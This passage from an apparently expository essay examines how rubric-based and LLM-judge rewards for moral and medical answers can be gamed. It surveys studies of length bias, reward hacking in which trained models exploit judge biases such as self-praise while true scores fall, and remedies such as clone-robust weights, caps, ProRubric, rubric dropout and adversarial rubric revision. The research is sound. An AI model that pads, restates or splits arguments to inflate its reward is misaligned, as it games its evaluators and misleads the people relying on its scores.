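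To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the researchers deleted the general remarks instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content therefore made some difference, but most of the credit didn't depend on it. If judges of moral arguments behave similarly, a vague remark that "commitments matter" might earn nearly as much credit as an explanation of why Ana's promise counts here.

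Missing criteria cause the opposite problem by letting real faults go unpenalized. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric for the question "What is the capital of France?" that checks only the capital's name, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. Similarly, an argument for the lift could earn full credit despite a false claim about Ben if no criterion covers Ben.

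### Do judges prefer longer answers?

If judges favored long answers for their length alone, a learner could raise its score by padding, even if the padding met no criterion. Studies from 2025 and 2026 differ on how common this preference is.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models judge summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. When every summary had to be about a tenth as long as its article, the longer one won 57%. The original preference for longer summaries may have been partly justified, since a longer summary can contain more information. *AudioJudge* (2025) partly avoids this problem by looking at pairs of spoken answers that had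 received equal ratings. Every audio model in the study preferred the longer answers.

Some other judges seem to distinguish padding from substance. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), all five judges tested preferred complete answers to truncated ones in 88% to 100% of cases. When the extra length was only filler, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked the longer answer down, while the other three tended to favour it.

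Reward models, which score answers for use in training, can favor either wordy or concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. One chose the correct answer 84% of the time when it was the wordy option, but only 50% of the time when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the correct answer was concise. The most extreme of these chose the correct answer 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was wordy.

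*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for length among 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of general conversation tasks. The largest bias was 0.010, but the researchers warn against assuming the result holds for other tasks or rubrics.

A developer therefore has to test whether a particular judge gives longer text higher scores on a particular task. Most of these studies also vary only overall length. The closest they come to testing repetition is adding filler, and none isolates the effect of restating an argument in new words.

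Even a preference that is easy to overlook can matter once training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They tried four biases on each of two sets of tasks. In six of the eight settings, the learner came to exploit the bias, and its reward kept rising while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. With the bonus for self-praise, a model trained on medical questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without any bias.

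The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 of training. It tended to begin sooner when the feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and later when it was rarer in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears alongside good work, training reinforces both. The number of arguments may be such a feature, since a good answer to a moral question usually considers several things. If so, a learner could discover early in training that giving more arguments increases its reward.

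### From medical answers to moral ones

Nearly all of this evidence concerns medical, scientific or general answers, and the models the researchers trained had at most 32 billion parameters. The same incentives should apply to any moral score that adds up separate points and relies on an imperfect judge. *MoReBench* has both features and, like the medical rubrics, gives little weight to avoiding faults. But a learner may not respond to these incentives as strongly as in medicine, since writing improved under similar training.

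The closest evidence about morality comes from tests that involved no training. Zhu and Lazar found that the gap between models' scores for lists of criteria and for ordinary answers was wider for small models. Mistral 7B scored 85.7 for its lists and 54.1 for its answers. The judge's instructions differed slightly between the two tests, but a gap of more than 30 points suggests that a learner could gain a lot by turning its answers into lists of considerations, which don't have to weigh the considerations against each other or recommend anything.

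Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, used a language model's score for moral reasoning as part of a training reward. Singh warns that such a reward may encourage longer answers, more hedging and more references to named ethical theories without changing the action the model chooses. The experiments don't rule this out.

None of these studies rewards a learner with a tally of moral arguments and then checks whether it chooses worse actions. Such a test would need a way to recognise worse actions. In medicine, the physicians' separate criteria revealed damage that the training reward had not shown. Experts wrote equally good arguments for opposite conclusions on the dilemmas in *MoReBench*, so a standard that could reveal the same damage in a moral adviser would be much harder to find.

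## Which ways of scoring resist such exploitation?

A learner gains nothing by repeating an argument if a copy leaves the score unchanged and a near-copy barely changes it. Voting theorists have studied a similar requirement since the 1980s. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls standing for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl called Michelle. He also nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

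Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks a candidate outside the group between them or tied with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether a clone wins or, if none does, which other candidate wins.

Clones split the vote in Tideman's school election, but under some other rules they help each other. The Borda count gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks another candidate lower. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins by 3 points to 2. If a near-copy of B then joins the race, and every voter ranks it just below B, A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points and B gets (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 7. B now wins, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

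Copies of an argument also help their own side. But arguments in a tally are more like voters than candidates, and two voters who agree should still have two votes. Restating a reason shouldn't make it count twice, so a tally has to discount similar arguments, even though it would be unfair to discount the votes of similar voters.

### Sharing one weight

The simplest method is to group the arguments that express the same reason and divide that reason's weight among them. Counting three wordings of Ana's promise at 20 each lowered the lift's score from +25 to −15. If the three wordings share a single weight of 20, each gets about 6.7, and the score is 60 − (20 + 10 + 5) = +25 again. A hundred wordings would get 0.2 each and give the same result.

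This is more complicated when the judge gives the wordings different weights. If a clear statement of the promise gets 20 and a weak one gets 5, the average is 12.5, so someone who favours the lift could weaken Ben's claim by adding a badly worded version. Using the highest weight prevents this but gives people a reason to submit more wordings. If the judge is equally likely to give any wording 15 or 25, the expected weight is 20 with one wording and 23.75 with three. It would be safer to have the judge weigh each group once, using a description that the learner didn't write.

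In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) apply Tideman's idea to systems that learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard method ranks answers by how often they win on average, much like the Borda count. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy of an answer can substantially change the rewards this method learns, however close the copy is to the original.

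They propose giving each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In their illustration, the possible answers form a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain three of its corners:

| Answer | Weight at first | Weight after adding a near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
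| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | none | 0.395 |

The last two answers have a combined weight of 0.42, only a little more than the 0.375 that (1, 1) had alone. Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the standard method's highest-rated topic from romance to art, but barely affected the weighted method. The test used one prompt and simulated readers, so it doesn't show how often copies cause trouble in practice.

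The near-copy in the table also takes almost all of the original's weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) criticise this feature in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. They want to combine many tests of AI systems into one score without favouring systems that do well on several similar tests. In a tally of reasons, someone could exploit this by adding "Ben says she promised", which would take most of the weight from "she promised" and be easier to dismiss than the original.

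Berriaud and Wattenhofer want near-copies to have nearly equal weights, but they show that this conflicts with making the copies' combined weight match the original's. Suppose a list contains one argument about the wrist and three wordings of the promise, two of which are much closer to each other than to the third. Dividing the weight step by step gives ½ to the wrist, ¼ to the third wording and ⅛ to each of the other two. If all three wordings are equally similar, each gets ⅙. So even when all three are almost identical, one may have twice the weight of another.

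Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore require near-copies to have similar weights and let the group's total vary slightly. The conflict matters less for a tally, because all three wordings count on the same side and only their total affects the score. It would matter if the judge accepted some wordings and rejected others.

Their method gives every item a surrounding region of the same size, and items share the weight wherever their regions overlap. Suppose the items lie on a line and each region extends 1 unit either way. Two items 10 units apart get half the weight each. Adding a copy 0.2 units beyond one of them raises the combined share of that item and its copy to 2.2/4.2, or 52%. If the copy is 1 unit away, their share is 60%. From 2 units onwards, the copy counts as a separate item and their share is 67%.

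These weights measure how distinctive an argument is, not how much it matters. The fuel is as distinctive as the broken wrist, so someone still has to supply the moral weights. Both methods also need a measure of how far apart two arguments are.

### Similar words and the same reason

Amgoud and David (2021), in *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, build similarity into the h-categoriser, the rule that divides 1 by 1 plus the total strength of an argument's attackers. Three attackers of strength 1 would normally leave an argument with a strength of 1/4. Suppose two of them are identical and the third has a similarity of α to both, on a scale from 0 to 1. One version of the method takes the attackers in order and multiplies each one's strength by 1 minus its greatest similarity to any earlier attacker. The attackers then have strengths of 1, 0 and 1 − α, and the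 argument they attack has

1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 − α) = 1 ÷ (3 − α)

which is 0.4 if α is 0.5.

Because this version uses only the *greatest* similarity, it can miss repetition that is spread over several arguments. For example, "Ana would break her promise and leave Ben alone with the boxes" adds nothing to a list that already contains the promise and the boxes, but it keeps half its strength if its similarity to each is 0.5. Amgoud and David leave removing the exact overlap to future work.

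Their earlier paper, *An Adjustment Function for Dealing with Similarities* (2020), spreads the discount by letting similar arguments weaken one another. For n identical arguments that each start at strength 1, the adjusted strength d satisfies d = 1 ÷ (1 + (n − 1)d). The totals are:

| Identical arguments | Strength of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
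| 100 | 0.096 | 9.6 |

The total grows roughly with the square root of the number of copies, so a learner that can produce copies easily can still raise its score by making more.

Both papers take the similarity scores as given, but assigning them is the hardest part. Counting shared words would misjudge both pairs of reasons in the 2021 paper's example about lowering taxes. "Better living standards for all" and "Better working standards for all" differ by only one word but are completely different reasons, while "Better living standards for all" and "Improving quality of life" are the same reason but have no words in common.

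Software that compares meanings makes both kinds of mistake too. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used such software to group the criteria in a rubric about an elbow injury common in small children. The software grouped naming the injury correctly with stating the usual age range, a separate requirement, and put two criteria about the peak age of 2 to 3 years in different groups.

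People can also disagree about similarity. Amgoud and David's earlier paper treats "reducing distant imports" and "increasing local trade" as one idea for cutting carbon emissions. But a country could reduce imports by buying less of everything, without increasing local trade.

Sharing and discounting mainly address restating, one of the four ways to raise a score. They counter splitting only if the parts look alike, and they don't stop a learner from choosing actions that are easy to argue for or leaving out objections. They also reduce the weight of real reasons when the software wrongly merges them.

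### A cap for each value

A scorer could instead group arguments by the value they appeal to and cap the total credit each value can receive. This resembles Wedgwood's sum over values and serves the same purpose as counting only the reasons on which the conclusion depends.

To compare this with sharing, suppose someone splits Ana's promise into "I would break my word" (20), "Ben would trust me less" (10) and "friends should be able to rely on each other" (10), although together they deserve only 20. In another case, Ana has also promised to help Beth that afternoon, which is a second real reason against the lift, with a weight of 20. Suppose too that the software treats "she promised Ben" and "she promised Beth" as copies. The lift's scores are:

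| Rule | Promise in three wordings | Promise split into three parts | Promises to Ben and Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add everything | −15 | +5 | +5 |
| Share weight among similar wordings | +25 | +5 | +25 |
| Cap fidelity at 20 | +25 | +25 | +25 |
| Cap fidelity at 20 per person | +25 | +25 | +5 |
| Correct score | +25 | +25 | +5 |

The cap per person gives the right result in all three cases, but it would fail if Ana had made Ben two separate promises, to help him move and to return his van by noon. A learner could also get around either cap by presenting "friends should be able to rely on each other" as a point about friendship instead of fidelity. Someone other than the learner therefore has to sort the arguments, using values that don't overlap. Choosing those values and their caps requires much of the moral judgement that the tally was supposed to organise.

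If the sorting is right, a cap limits what a learner can gain by restating or splitting reasons. But if the judge is unreliable, rewording an argument still gives it more chances to be accepted, as it does under a rubric. A cap also helps when an action is easy to argue for only because the designers listed one consideration several times. It doesn't help when one reason is easier to establish than another, or when nobody mentions the objections.

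### Criteria that count only together

The training experiments test other remedies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a reward meant to stop an answer from making up for a missed critical criterion by meeting easy ones. It sorts the medical criteria into two to five groups that match the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what the patient should do next. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets all of that group's criteria.

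Suppose three criteria each have a weight of 1, and a model meets two of them 90% of the time and the third only 10% of the time. Under a weighted sum, improving any of them by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 to the expected score. If the three count only together and the model meets them independently, the expected score is

3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243

Raising an easy criterion from 90% to 100% adds 0.027, but raising the hard one from 10% to 20% adds 0.243, which is nine times as much.

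ProRubric also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit. The researchers trained a model with four billion parameters three times with each reward and averaged the results:

| Reward used in training | Score on physicians' criteria | Score on criteria for each question |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
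| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

For the last row, the judge read the whole list and gave a single score, which worked about as well as ProRubric. A version that gave partial credit for each group also did about as well, at 36.3. The improvement therefore seems to come from not scoring every criterion separately, rather than from the all-or-nothing rule. But an overall score is harder to check, because it doesn't show how much each criterion contributed.

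None of these rewards brought the model back to its original score on the physicians' criteria. Training it to imitate example answers, without any reward, raised that score to 66.3. ProRubric still adds up the credit for different groups, so extra material can still raise the total, and answers from the model trained with it grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. ProRubric also did slightly worse than the weighted sum (61.1 against 62.9) on a research benchmark where broad coverage was part of the task.

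The researchers also repeated their test with edited answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it, which had raised scores substantially under the weighted sum, lowered them by 0.3 points when the same criteria were grouped and raised them by only 2.2 under ProRubric. Recommending a needless high-risk test lowered scores by 5.8 points under ProRubric, but deleting the most important advice still lowered them by only 2.2.

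Grouping criteria makes it harder to raise a score with whatever is easy to argue for, and failure clauses can penalise some omissions. But grouping doesn't prevent double counting. A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, so listing a criterion twice makes the whole group count for more.

The all-or-nothing rule also suits advice better than it suits reasons. Good advice to Ana should mention both the wrist and the promise. But if we grouped the promise with Ben's boxes and Ben then hired movers, the promise would lose its weight too, even though Ana would still be breaking it.

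### Leaving out criteria at random

Rubric Dropout removes a random selection of criteria at each step of training. The learner can't rely on any one criterion, so a trick that satisfies only that criterion earns reward less often. The method scores all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

Yang, Guo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and every 20 steps a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to a separate set of questions. Without dropout, the medical score Claude gave the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

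Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The best scores during training changed much less, so dropping criteria mainly slowed the later decline. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were dropped. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the answers was also slightly worse, perhaps because the model was learning to exploit them. Nearly all these results come from single training runs.

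Dropout doesn't correct for repetition, even on average. If each argument in Ana's list with three wordings of the promise has a 50% chance of staying, the lift's average score is −7.5, half of the original −15, so its sign is still wrong. All three wordings are dropped only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time, so at least one usually remains to reward the same behaviour.

Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block. This raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across six combinations of subject and model size. But if a promise worth 20 is listed three times and the block is kept half the time, the promise still has an average weight of 30, compared with 10 if it were listed once.

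So dropout makes exploiting particular criteria less reliable but doesn't fully close any of the four routes. It can't reveal an objection that nobody listed. It also sometimes removes important reasons. Whenever the stranger's treatment drops out and Ana's other reasons stay, the lift scores −35 and training rewards leaving him at the roadside. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that should never drop out, but haven't tried it.

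### Paying an opponent to find the faults

Another approach is to look for weaknesses before training begins. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues have one model write a bad answer that meets every criterion in a rubric. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses credit and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The process can repeat for up to seven rounds.

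The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better answer was already known. The revised rubrics picked it 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. When used as training rewards, the revised rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. On one set of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement didn't come from much longer lists.

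Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the opponent only described possible faults instead of producing an actual bad answer. On one set of difficult conversations it was 69.1%, below the 74.7% for rubrics without any revision. Unconfirmed objections can evidently lead to criteria that penalise good answers.

The method also requires criteria that an answer could fail one at a time, which suggests that an opponent could test for duplicate reasons by looking for a situation in which one reason holds without the other. There is none for "she promised" and "she gave her word", so they should share a weight. But Ben might have forgotten the promise, so "she promised" can hold without "Ben is counting on her". The test doesn't rule out partial overlap, however. Ana could break a promise without leaving Ben any boxes to carry, yet in her actual situation the broken promise and the boxes left for Ben may share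 5 units of weight.

An opponent can address all four routes by pointing out repetitions, questioning the weight of split reasons, raising objections that the learner left out, and asking for better evidence when a weighty reason is hard to establish. In the earlier example, the lift's expected score was −4 because the judge accepted the argument from the wrist only 20% of the time. If an opponent insists that somebody examine the wrist, and the judge then accepts that argument 60% of the time while still accepting the argument from the promise 80% of the time, the expected score becomes 0.6 × 60 − 0.8 × 20 = +20.

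This takes many more model calls, and the judge's mistakes can enter the revised rubric. An opponent rewarded for the number of its objections would, like the learner, have an incentive to restate and split them. Rewarding it only for objections that survive a check for duplicates would reduce this incentive, but the check would again require judging which arguments express the same reason. If it wrongly merged the promises to Ben and Beth, the opponent would get no reward for pointing out the second.
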